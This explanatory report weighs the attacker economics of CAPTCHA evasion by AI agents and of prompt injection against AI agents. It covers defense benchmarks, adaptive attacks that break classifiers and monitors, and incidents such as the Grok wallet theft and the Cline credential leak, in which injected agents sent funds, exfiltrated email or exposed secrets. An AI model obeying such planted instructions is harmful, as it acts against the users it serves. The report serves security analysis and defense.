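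Ousat and colleagues conclude that reCAPTCHA v3 adds no measurable marginal cost once an attacker has a trusted browser and account. This undermines the friction argument, which relies on the attacker paying again for every attempt. If a trusted account costs A and lasts for n attempts, its cost per attempt is

A / n

Suppose an account costs $5 and CAPTCHA answers cost $1 per 1,000, or a tenth of a cent each. An attacker who uses the account for 100 sign-ups pays 5 cents per sign-up, 50 times the price of an answer. Over 10,000 sign-ups, the account costs a twentieth of a cent per sign-up, half the price of an answer. Attackers pay for every answer but only once for the account, so the defense would mostly burden small attackers and have little effect on large ones.

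Raising the threshold would not help. Agents that score 0.9 or more would still pass at 0.8, and the site would only turn away more people.

How much this weakens the friction argument depends on A and n, and the researchers measured neither under realistic conditions. They already had a suitable account, so they report no purchase price. Earlier prices for phone-verified Gmail accounts are a poor guide, because sellers had created those accounts in bulk, and newly created accounts did not pass in this study.

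It is also unclear how long a trusted account would last. The scores stayed high over hundreds of logins, but all of them were to the researchers' own page. An attacker who opens thousands of accounts on other people's websites would leave a much more suspicious trail. Google can see when the same account or browser appears on many sites that use reCAPTCHA, and could lower its score. If Google did this after 100 sign-ups, the $5 price of the account in the example would substantially deter spammers.

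Each login also took the agent between one and three and a half minutes on average and required a language model to process thousands of words. Ousat and colleagues don't attribute this time and processing to the defense, since an agent would need the same work on an unprotected page. But a spammer could fill in an unprotected form with a simple script. If reCAPTCHA v3 forces him to switch to an agent, the extra time and processing are friction too, but the study doesn't show whether it forces that switch.

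The testbed has other limits:

- The researchers used only desktop versions of Chrome and related browsers, so the results may not apply to phones or to other browsers.
- Every page had a plain login form and a fixed threshold. A real website could add its own records of customers, and a phone check or other secondary defense behind the score.
- The study didn't measure how many honest visitors each defense would turn away.
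- Google can change its scoring at any time, and the researchers could observe only the resulting score.

Nguyen and colleagues found that solving services encourage their workers to build up their accounts' history to improve their scores. Attackers have also used machine learning to raise a score without a trusted account. Ousat and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which a program learned how to behave from reCAPTCHA v3's scores and evaded detection up to 99.6 percent of the time. The program needed months of training, so this attack too takes a lot of effort to set up but little for each attempt.

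### Vendors test their rivals

Other tests of hidden detection come mostly from companies that sell it. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* compared five products, including the company's own. Simple scripts, tools that take over a person's browser, and AI agents each carried out five tasks, such as writing a product review. Ten trials of each combination made 150 automated visits per product.

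The products caught between 33 and 87 percent of these visits. Roundtable's own product caught the most, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha, while Turnstile and another product that mainly checks the device caught the fewest. Roundtable attributes the gap to how AI agents behave. They often run in real browsers, so the device looks normal, but they click with perfect precision and type at an unnaturally even pace. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent still got past reCAPTCHA v3.

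In the October 2026 edition of this benchmark, reCAPTCHA v3 caught 72 to 100 percent of the runs by three AI agents but none of the runs by a disguised scripted browser. Roundtable ran only 20 trials for each combination, and a detector that misses all 20 could still have a true detection rate as high as 14 percent. The result therefore shows a serious weakness, though perhaps not a total one.

Detecting ordinary AI agents at a high rate therefore gives a site little protection from an adaptive attacker, who would use the disguised script instead. The script's success also suggests that attackers don't need an expensive agent to pass reCAPTCHA v3.

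AI agents using an unfamiliar browser did badly both in this study and in that of Ousat and colleagues. The agents that passed every time had borrowed an established identity, so the two studies' results differ less than they seem to.

Resemble AI, another vendor, published even more lopsided figures. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that six detection tools each caught at most 14.8 percent of the disguised agents in the company's test, while its own product caught at least 98.8 percent. The company did not say how many trials it ran or how often its product mistakes people for bots.

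Roundtable did not measure that error rate in its earlier benchmark either, which makes the rankings hard to use. Any product can catch more bots if it is allowed to block more people. A fair comparison would set each product to block the same share of real visitors, say 1 percent, and then count the bots it stops.

### From "human?" to "authorized?"

Even a detector that perfectly distinguished people from software would now lead many websites to block or admit the wrong visitors. A customer may send an AI agent to book a flight, and the airline wants the sale. A site that blocked all software and admitted all people would turn away that customer and let in a worker paid to open spam accounts.

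This matters more as automated traffic grows. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive said that 57.4 percent of requests for web content were automated, PPC Land reports. HUMAN Security (2026), which sells bot detection, says that traffic from AI agents and agent-operated browsers grew by 7,851 percent in a year, though from a very small base. Most of these agents looked at products, but a growing number logged in to accounts or went to the checkout.

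These counts are uncertain because detection systems can count only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern (Fortune, 2026).

HUMAN Security describes the change as a move from "bot or not" to "trust or not". Forrester's *Secure The Future Of Internet Traffic As Agents Take Over* similarly argues that detecting bots is no longer enough, and that companies need to know which customer an agent belongs to and what it may do for them. Both views suit companies with new products to sell, but the flight example shows that the problem is real.

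Google has changed its product in the same direction. Ousat and colleagues report that it has combined reCAPTCHA v2 and v3 under the name Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which also covers account and payment protection. Pages still obtain and check tokens in the same way, so the researchers expect the weaknesses they found to remain.

A more radical change is to let honest agents identify themselves. @IT's *AIエージェント時代、CAPTCHAは消えるのか?* (2026) describes Web Bot Auth, a method promoted by Cloudflare and by Browserbase, which runs browsers for AI agents. The agent presents a digitally signed statement of who operates it, and the website verifies the signature. The site can then admit agents from operators it trusts and treat anonymous software with more suspicion.

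Browserbase argues that any task with a correct answer will eventually be automated, so no puzzle can permanently tell humans from machines. A signature avoids that problem because solving puzzles well doesn't help anyone forge one. Browserbase has an interest in getting its customers' agents past website defenses.

Signed identity helps a site only with agents that choose to use it. An attacker's agent can leave out the signature and pretend to be a person, so the site still needs a way to judge unsigned visitors. If signatures became common among honest agents, a site could be much stricter with software that hides what it is. At present, strictness can hold back the wrong agents. Comet stopped at the login form because its maker had told it to, while less cautious agents carried on.

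Ousat and colleagues recommend making trust harder to transfer. Apple and Google already let app owners check that a request comes from a genuine device. If a good score were tied to one physical device, an attacker who wanted a thousand trusted identities might have to buy a thousand devices, and that expense would restore the friction. This could also shut out people whose devices don't support the check.

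Neither a signature nor a genuine device guarantees that the agent will behave well. An operator may have dishonest customers, and Forrester warns that an approved agent may start to act maliciously. That can happen even when its user and operator are honest. If an agent follows a prompt injection on a web page, its next request will still carry a valid signature, because the signature identifies the agent's operator, not the person whose instructions it is following.

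## How often do prompt injection defenses fail, and what does an attempt cost?

One hostile web page can make an honest, properly signed agent act against its user. Developers try to make this unlikely with defenses at several points between the agent reading the page and taking its next action.

Developers first train the model to resist planted instructions by giving it tasks that contain them and rewarding it for finishing the user's task anyway. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated version, in which an attacking model learns to write injections and OpenAI trains its other models to resist them. Other defenses need no extra training and change only the text around the task. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it, while prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material.

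A developer can also put a classifier in front of the model. This is a separate, usually smaller model that reads each email or web page first and blocks anything it classifies as an attack.

Action monitors screen an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic has added a classifier that does this for a coding agent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). OpenAI's coding tool Codex has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second model can block certain risky commands.

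None of these defenses is guaranteed to work, because each relies on a model to judge text that the attacker may have written. The agent's model receives its instructions and the hostile page as the same kind of text. A classifier that screens text before the agent reads it has the same difficulty, since a request to email the guest list to an organizer can be harmless in one message and an attack in another. A monitor that checks the agent's actions before they are carried out still has to determine whether the user wanted that email sent.

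Stacking the defenses helps if they fail in different cases. Suppose the model follows 5 percent of injections, the classifier misses 10 percent and the monitor misses 10 percent. If the failures are independent, one in 2,000 injections gets through. But an attacker can look for a text that fools all three. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) kept getting past both the model and the detectors, even when they combined several detectors.

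### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to measure a defense is to run a fixed list of known attacks against it. AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated office and travel tasks, comes with such attacks. But a defense's designers have often seen the listed attacks or similar ones, and an attacker will also try attacks that aren't on the list.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a recent test of Auto Mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code that replaces permission requests with an automatic safety check. Anthropic hired an outside firm, which ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this particular system, and it worked roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small number of trials. His attack never told the model to do anything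 harmful, so it differed in part from the attacks that prompt injection tests look for, but that difference would not have protected the user.

Nasr and colleagues made the same comparison on a larger scale by attacking twelve published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Ten of the defenses guard against prompt injection, and two guard against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden help from the model.

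For most of these ten, the researchers used an automated search. One language model wrote candidate injections, and the researchers tried them on the defended agent. Another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the first model used the scores and the agent's responses to write better candidates. The search could query the agent up to 800 times in each of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. For the defenses they tested outside AgentDojo, the researchers mainly trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each example.

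They got success rates above 90 percent against most of the twelve defenses. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2 percent with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and the search raised it to 96 percent. The table shows results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI and PIGuard are classifiers. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and treats any action that occurs both times as a sign of an injection.

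| Defense | Success of fixed attack | Success of adaptive search | Median queries to first success | User tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
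| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The adaptive rates measure the share of scenarios in which the search found at least one working injection before it ran out of queries, not the share of attempts that worked. The search did less well when OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini ran the agent, succeeding in 75 percent of scenarios without a defense and in 47 to 81 percent with one. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger query budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't test this.

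The researchers also held a contest with 40 challenges, $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 participants, who could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 percent, so the group's 100 percent success rate depended on having many people try.

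Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge in the contest, but most submissions failed. For example, only 1.1 percent worked against GPT-5 at medium effort with the MELON defense. Alone, that number could make the defense look strong. The rates per submission are also hard to compare, because the contest rewarded short injections and people kept resubmitting trimmed versions of ones that already worked. In several challenges, the rate was higher with a defense than without it, which probably reflects who took part and how often they resubmitted more than the effect of the defense.

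The models in this study date from 2025, and developers have improved their training since. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks succeed today, but they still give good reason to distrust a low attack success rate measured on a fixed test.

### Legitimate work that gets blocked

The last column of the table shows how much the defenses hinder an honest user. With no attack, the agent completed 74 percent of its tasks without a defense and 39 percent with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard was the hardest of these defenses to beat, but it blocked so much that the agent failed nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would still be harder to beat if someone tuned it to a tolerable rate of false alarms. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching hardly hindered the agent here, but they stopped almost no attacks.

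PromptGuard raised few false alarms in this table, but during an attack it can still keep users from finishing their work, because it discards the whole email or document along with the information they needed. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a test in which an agent protected by PromptGuard finished only 16.19 percent of its users' tasks under one attack. That could be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt someone's work.

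As with risk scores, false alarms can far outnumber the attacks caught when attacks are rare. Suppose an office assistant reads 100,000 documents, of which ten contain injections, and its classifier wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The assistant will block about 1,000 legitimate documents to catch at most ten attacks. Asking the user about each flagged document instead would add about 1,000 decisions, and the user may soon start approving everything.

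Training can avoid much of this loss in performance. In the study that Help Net Security describes, researchers from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to check, before each action, whether it served the user's request. With no attack, one of these models completed 64.95 percent of its tasks, up from 61.86 percent before the training. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10 percent of 40 scenarios, which the researchers had chosen for being easy to attack.

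### What developers report now

Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks has worked poorly, and only training against attacks that keep improving has produced meaningful robustness. OpenAI took the second approach with GPT-Red, which it used to train GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report published with the model, reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red's success rate per attempt fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent.

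This is a large improvement, but OpenAI tested the model against the same kind of attacker it was trained to resist, so it may do worse against other kinds. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers trained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks from one automated tool and another copy on 4,282 from a different tool. On the 40 hard scenarios, the most successful of three unfamiliar attacks hijacked the first copy 19 times and the second 11 times. The larger collection gave weaker protection in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks, so a model could train on thousands of attacks and still learn little about new ones.

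Gray Swan, a company that specializes in attacking AI systems, also tested Astra for OpenAI, using 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions. The attacks covered coding, the use of other software tools, and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5 percent for Astra, compared with 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

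Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, released in July, are lower still. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.2 percent for one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios in a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. The true rate could be as high as 2.3 percent even if those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, and it could be higher because attackers don't choose at random.

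Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers. It did worse than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen.

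Gray Swan has since started publishing its own comparison, which it says it pays for and controls. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download, failed 94.3 percent of the time.

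| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Each attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | Scenarios, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | One attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Scenarios, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's tracker | Within 15 attacks | 2.3% |
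| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan's tracker | Within 15 attacks | 94.3% |

These numbers can't be used as a ranking, even where Gray Swan supplied the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 percent in OpenAI's report and 20.0 percent in Anthropic's because the two companies used different sets of attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* also warns that the numbers are a poor guide to how likely a particular company is to suffer a breach. That depends on who attacks the company and what its agents read.

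The setting can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a computer through the screen and reasoned at length before acting. Extra safeguards around the model can make a comparable difference. VentureBeat also reports that safeguards cut the share of attempts that hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent from 31.5 percent to 0.5 percent.

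### What repeated attempts add up to

Anthropic once reported a success rate of 1 percent for its browser agent against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk, and repetition is the main reason. For n independent attempts, each with success rate p, the formula for retried CAPTCHAs becomes

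1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.01, that comes to 10 percent after ten attempts, 63 percent after 100 and over 99 percent after 500.

Real attempts are not independent. The next table compares reported results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
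|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because a single average hides large differences between scenarios. If attacks succeed 2 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the rest, the average is 1 percent. But after 100 attempts in each scenario, the attacker has succeeded in only 43 percent of them, and more attempts can't raise that above 50 percent.

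The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because an adaptive attacker learns from failure. AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, so the formula, with p = 0, predicts that it never will. Yet the automated search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios by changing the text. Nasr and colleagues observed this learning when they attacked Data Sentinel, a defense that tests incoming text with a secret word. The attacking model's early proposals all failed, then a few partly worked, and the model quickly refined those into one that got past the defense.

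If the agent is a commercial product, an attacker can also buy an account, test injections privately on his own copy, and send out only the one that works best. His victims then face an injection whose success rate can be far higher than the average over everything he tried. Developers can respond by looking for accounts that keep testing injections, much as forums block an address after several wrong CAPTCHA answers.

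The dependence between attempts matters to the defender as well. Suppose 10,000 people use the same assistant and each receives an injection with an average success rate of 1 percent. If the outcomes were independent, each round of injections would work on about 100 people's assistants. But they all use the same model, so most injections might fail on everyone while an occasional one works on thousands. The long-run average is the same, but a provider would find the second case much harder to prepare for.

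### What a working injection costs

CAPTCHA answers have a market price, but the best measurements of prompt injection cited here, from Nasr and colleagues, are in queries rather than money. The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense that can be broken by a cluster of graphics processors running for a day doesn't offer real security.

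Motoyama and colleagues judged CAPTCHAs by a different standard, under which a defense that forced an attacker to spend a day on such a cluster would succeed if that day cost more than the attack brought in. By that standard, a useful measure of a prompt injection defense is how many extra queries it forces the attacker to make. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before an attack succeeded was 13 with no defense, about the same with spotlighting, and 46 with PIGuard. Switching to GPT-5 Mini with no defense raised it to 58. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the work somewhat.

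At a hypothetical price of two cents per query, the median attack on Gemini would cost 26 cents without a defense and 92 cents with PIGuard, and a full search of 800 queries would cost $16. The attacker would also have to pay for the model that writes the candidates. A working injection looks expensive next to CAPTCHA answers, since 92 cents would buy 920 of them at $1 per 1,000.

Human labor probably costs more. The contest's prizes came to $500 per challenge, but most participants won nothing, so paying wages for the same work would have cost more than that.

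These costs are mostly one-time, which is the important difference from paying people to solve CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA answer works only once, but an attacker who has found a working injection can send it to many people. Each further attempt costs him only one more email or web page, and the victim or the victim's employer pays for the AI model that reads it. In this respect, an injection is more like the forum solver Xrumer than a paid worker.

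If developing an injection costs D, sending it costs c each time, and it succeeds with probability q in each of N uses before the developer blocks it, the average cost per success is

(D + N × c) / (N × q)

If D = $500, c = $0.001 and q = 0.6, each success costs about $83 when the injection lasts for ten uses and about 8.5 cents when it lasts for 10,000.

How long an injection keeps working therefore matters at least as much as what it cost to find, but none of the success rates above measures how long injections last. Some attacks keep working on newer models. Gray Swan collected the attacks in OpenAI's test by April 2026, and some still worked on Astra, which came out in September. But an injection written for one person's calendar may fail on someone with different software or a different request, and the attacker then has to pay part of D again.

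## Does raising the attacker's cost still work when one success is worth a lot?

An injection that works 1 percent of the time may be worthless to an attacker or very profitable, depending on what he gets when it works. With success rate p, payoff per success V and marginal cost c, an attempt pays on average whenever pV is greater than c. To deter an attacker who cares only about profit, a defense has to keep p below

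c / V

Suppose a spammer wants free accounts worth $0.01 each and pays $0.002 per attempt. He breaks even if 20 percent of his attempts succeed. If a defense lets only 15 percent through, each one-cent account costs him about 1.3 cents, so he has no reason to continue.

Suppose an attacker wants an AI agent to send him $10,000, and each attempt costs him $0.10. He breaks even at a success rate of 0.001 percent, or one success in 100,000 attempts. At a success rate of 1 percent, which is 1,000 times higher, each attempt earns him $100 on average. If the defender couldn't lower that rate, he would have to make every attempt cost more than $100 to make the attack unprofitable.

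Attacks on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 reportedly succeed in about 0.2 percent of attempts. Even at that rate, an attempt that costs ten cents and could yield $10,000 returns $20 on average. The defense would deter this attacker only if the payoff were below $50.

It is also hard to show that a success rate is low enough. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. But even if the emails were independent attempts by capable attackers, the true success rate could be as high as 0.05 percent. At a $10,000 payoff, each email would then be worth $5 to the attacker on average. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 0.001 percent would take about 300,000 failures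 in a row.

The attempts in the challenge also cost the defender more than the attackers. Irarrázaval spent $500 to have the model read the emails, or about eight cents each, while the senders paid almost nothing.

### Spreading the cost of development

The attacker also has to find an injection that works. If this costs him F once, and he can use the injection on N targets, his profit is

N × (pV − c) − F

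If the attacker has 1,000 targets and a 1 percent success rate, with the same $10,000 payoff and ten-cent attempts, he makes $99,900 before subtracting F, so he profits as long as finding the injection costs less than that. At the hypothetical price of two cents per query, $99,900 would pay for more than 6,000 automated searches of 800 queries each.

The next table shows the most he could spend on development without losing money, for the same payoff and marginal cost.

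| Success rate | 10 targets | 100 targets | 1,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $999 | $9,990 | $99,900 |
| 0.2% | $199 | $1,990 | $19,900 |
| 0.01% | $9 | $90 | $900 |
| 0.001% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A defense can therefore deter some attacks without lowering the success rate below c/V. If an injection costs $500 to develop and succeeds 0.2 percent of the time, the attacker loses money if the developer blocks the injection after ten attempts, but makes money if it lasts for 100 attempts.

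At a 1 percent success rate, the attacker's expected return covers his $500 by the sixth attempt. To prevent this, the developer has to block the injection within five attempts. There is only a 5 percent chance that any of those five succeeds, so the developer would usually have to detect the injection before it had ever worked.

The cost of development may also be falling. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, summarizes a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that uses a similar formula for software attacks in general: the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and exploiting the weakness. They argue that if language models make this work much cheaper, attackers can profit from targets that weren't worth attacking before. A defense that was too expensive to break last year may therefore stop deterring attackers even if it gets no weaker.

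### Where the comparison with CAPTCHAs fails

A CAPTCHA answer works only once, so a spammer without his own solver must buy a new answer for each CAPTCHA, and the market price sets a minimum for his marginal cost. An attacker who can reuse a prompt injection has no such minimum on his marginal cost.

In some cases the victims' own software makes the copies. Willison describes an attack on Microsoft's Copilot for Word that Håkon Måløy discovered. An attacker hides instructions in a document that someone later uses as a source. Copilot may follow the instructions and copy them into the new document, which can then infect the next one. Måløy demonstrated this and reported it to Microsoft, which had not found a fix for the whole class of attack after 144 days. An attacker using this method would have to prepare only the first document.

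Defenders against prompt injection also lack the advantage that Motoyama and colleagues saw in CAPTCHAs, because the attacker creates something new and the defender has to recognize it. A website could make Xrumer's solver useless by changing its puzzle, but a developer has no equivalent change that would defeat all existing injections.

OpenAI has tried to recover some of this advantage by inventing attacks itself. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacking model writes an injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent. It reads the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to outsiders, and revises the injection before trying again. This should help OpenAI find many attacks before criminals do, but OpenAI still won't know how many are left.

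A successful prompt injection can also be worth far more than a solved CAPTCHA. At the typical 2013 price of $40 per 1,000, an attacker would have to sell 250,000 fake Twitter accounts to make $10,000. A single successful attack on an agent that can send payments or read passwords might yield that much.

A victim can lose a great deal even when the attacker gains little. In a demonstration by OpenAI, an attacker plants an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the planted email and resigns on the user's behalf. The user might lose a job, but the attacker earns no money, so anyone who considered only the attacker's profit would conclude that he doesn't need to be deterred.

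Some attackers do not want money. A vandal may enjoy the damage, and a spy may value a document that nobody would buy. The threshold c/V still applies to them in principle, if V is the most they would pay for success, but a defender has no market price from which to estimate V.

### Reducing losses without deterring anyone

A defense can be worth having even if attacks remain profitable. Suppose 100,000 people each receive one injection, and each successful injection costs the victim $2,000. At a 1 percent success rate, 1,000 people lose a total of $2 million. A defense that cuts the rate to 0.2 percent reduces this to 200 people and $400,000. That saves people $1.6 million, even though the attacker may still make a large profit.

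The attacker could respond by sending five times as many injections, which would bring the number of victims back to 1,000. A spammer facing a CAPTCHA would have to buy five times as many answers to do the same, but the extra injections may cost their author almost nothing. The number of victims therefore stays lower only if something else limits the attempts, such as how many agents read the text or how soon the developer blocks it.

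A lower success rate may also send attackers elsewhere. Models differed greatly in Gray Swan's comparison, and an attacker looking for easy money would choose one of the weakest. That helps users of the stronger models, but it may not reduce the total harm.

The best argument for the analogy comes from older research on why far fewer computer crimes happen than are possible. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), by Florêncio and Herley, argues that people who attack millions of users at once have to make a profit on the whole operation. An attacker might occasionally get into a bank account by learning the name of the owner's dog, for example, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

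Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that trying to stop every possible attack makes sense where the stakes are very high, but is "entirely inappropriate" for protecting two billion internet users from financially motivated criminals. These criminals need attacks that work cheaply on large numbers of people, or an efficient way to find the few people worth attacking. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that attackers who put effort into each victim need wealth to be visible and concentrated in a few hands. They ignore most people because attacking them would lower the average return.

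The $10,000 example assumed that all 1,000 targets were equally valuable. If only one in 100 is worth $10,000 and the rest are worth nothing, the average payoff is $100. The threshold then rises from 0.001 percent to 0.1 percent, and the most the attacker could profitably spend on development falls from $99,900 to $900.

An attacker also has to turn stolen access into money. Someone with a stolen bank password still has to move the money past the bank's checks, and someone with a confidential contract has to find a buyer. If this work costs $9,000 and the theft brings in $10,000, V is only $1,000.

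AI agents may weaken both parts of this argument. Learning a million dogs' names was expensive because somebody had to do the work for each user. An injected agent that can read the inbox could do that work itself, and the victim would pay for it. In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated something close to this against Superhuman AI, an email assistant. According to Willison, when the user asked for a summary of recent mail, a planted email made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical information, to the attacker's online form. The attacker didn't need to know in advance whose inbox was worth reading.

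An agent that can make payments also saves an attacker much of the work of turning access into money. Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore applies less well to users of such an agent than to users of an email summarizer.

### What attackers have gained so far

The best-documented theft happened in early May 2026. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organization's incident database, reports that an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000, from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, had created the wallet automatically, and its founder said that nobody at xAI administered it. Grok's posts on the social network X controlled the wallet.

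BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that let it transfer funds. He then posted a message in Morse code on X. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok reportedly translated the message into plain English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens. This reconstruction is uncertain because the original message no longer exists and CryptoSlate could not examine it.

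BeInCrypto reports that about 80 percent of the funds have since gone back to Bankr and the rest is in dispute. If the attacker keeps the disputed share, he will have made roughly $30,000 to $40,000. At $30,000, an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success would have been worth $300. If each attempt cost ten cents, the attack would be unprofitable only if fewer than about three in a million attempts succeeded.

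Training Grok to resist injections might not have prevented the theft, because translating Morse code is usually a harmless request. Much of the problem was that Bankr's bot treated a chatbot's public reply as an order to move money.

The second case involved Cline, an AI coding tool, and the attacker had no obvious financial gain. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's own account, explains that Cline had set up Anthropic's Claude to sort problem reports filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Claude could run commands, and anybody could file a report, so an attacker could put instructions for Claude in a report's title. Claude's commands could not publish a new version of Cline directly, but they could plant files in temporary storage that the publishing process also used, and so steal the credentials for releasing software.

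Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported this weakness on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until he published it on February 9, then removed the vulnerable system within 30 minutes. But while replacing its credentials, the company deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the still-active credential to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), citing a security blog, reports about 4,000 downloads and says the attacker had obtained the credential through an injected issue title.

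The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, without asking. Rizwan says it contained no malicious code and the attacker took no user data. The company still had to check every release from the previous two months. An attacker who wanted money could have used the same access to send harmful code to thousands of computers. An injection can therefore be worth much more to an attacker than what the hijacked agent itself can reach.

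These two cases don't show the average payoff, because people hear about unusual thefts and public mistakes, while a company may never find out that its assistant leaked a document.

Most other well-known cases are demonstrations by researchers. PromptArmor also showed that instructions hidden in a code project could make an agent from the data company Snowflake run an attacker's program. Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time, by leading it through a series of web links. Willison reports that the companies fixed these flaws. The demonstrations show that the attacks were possible, but not that a criminal could have made money from them.

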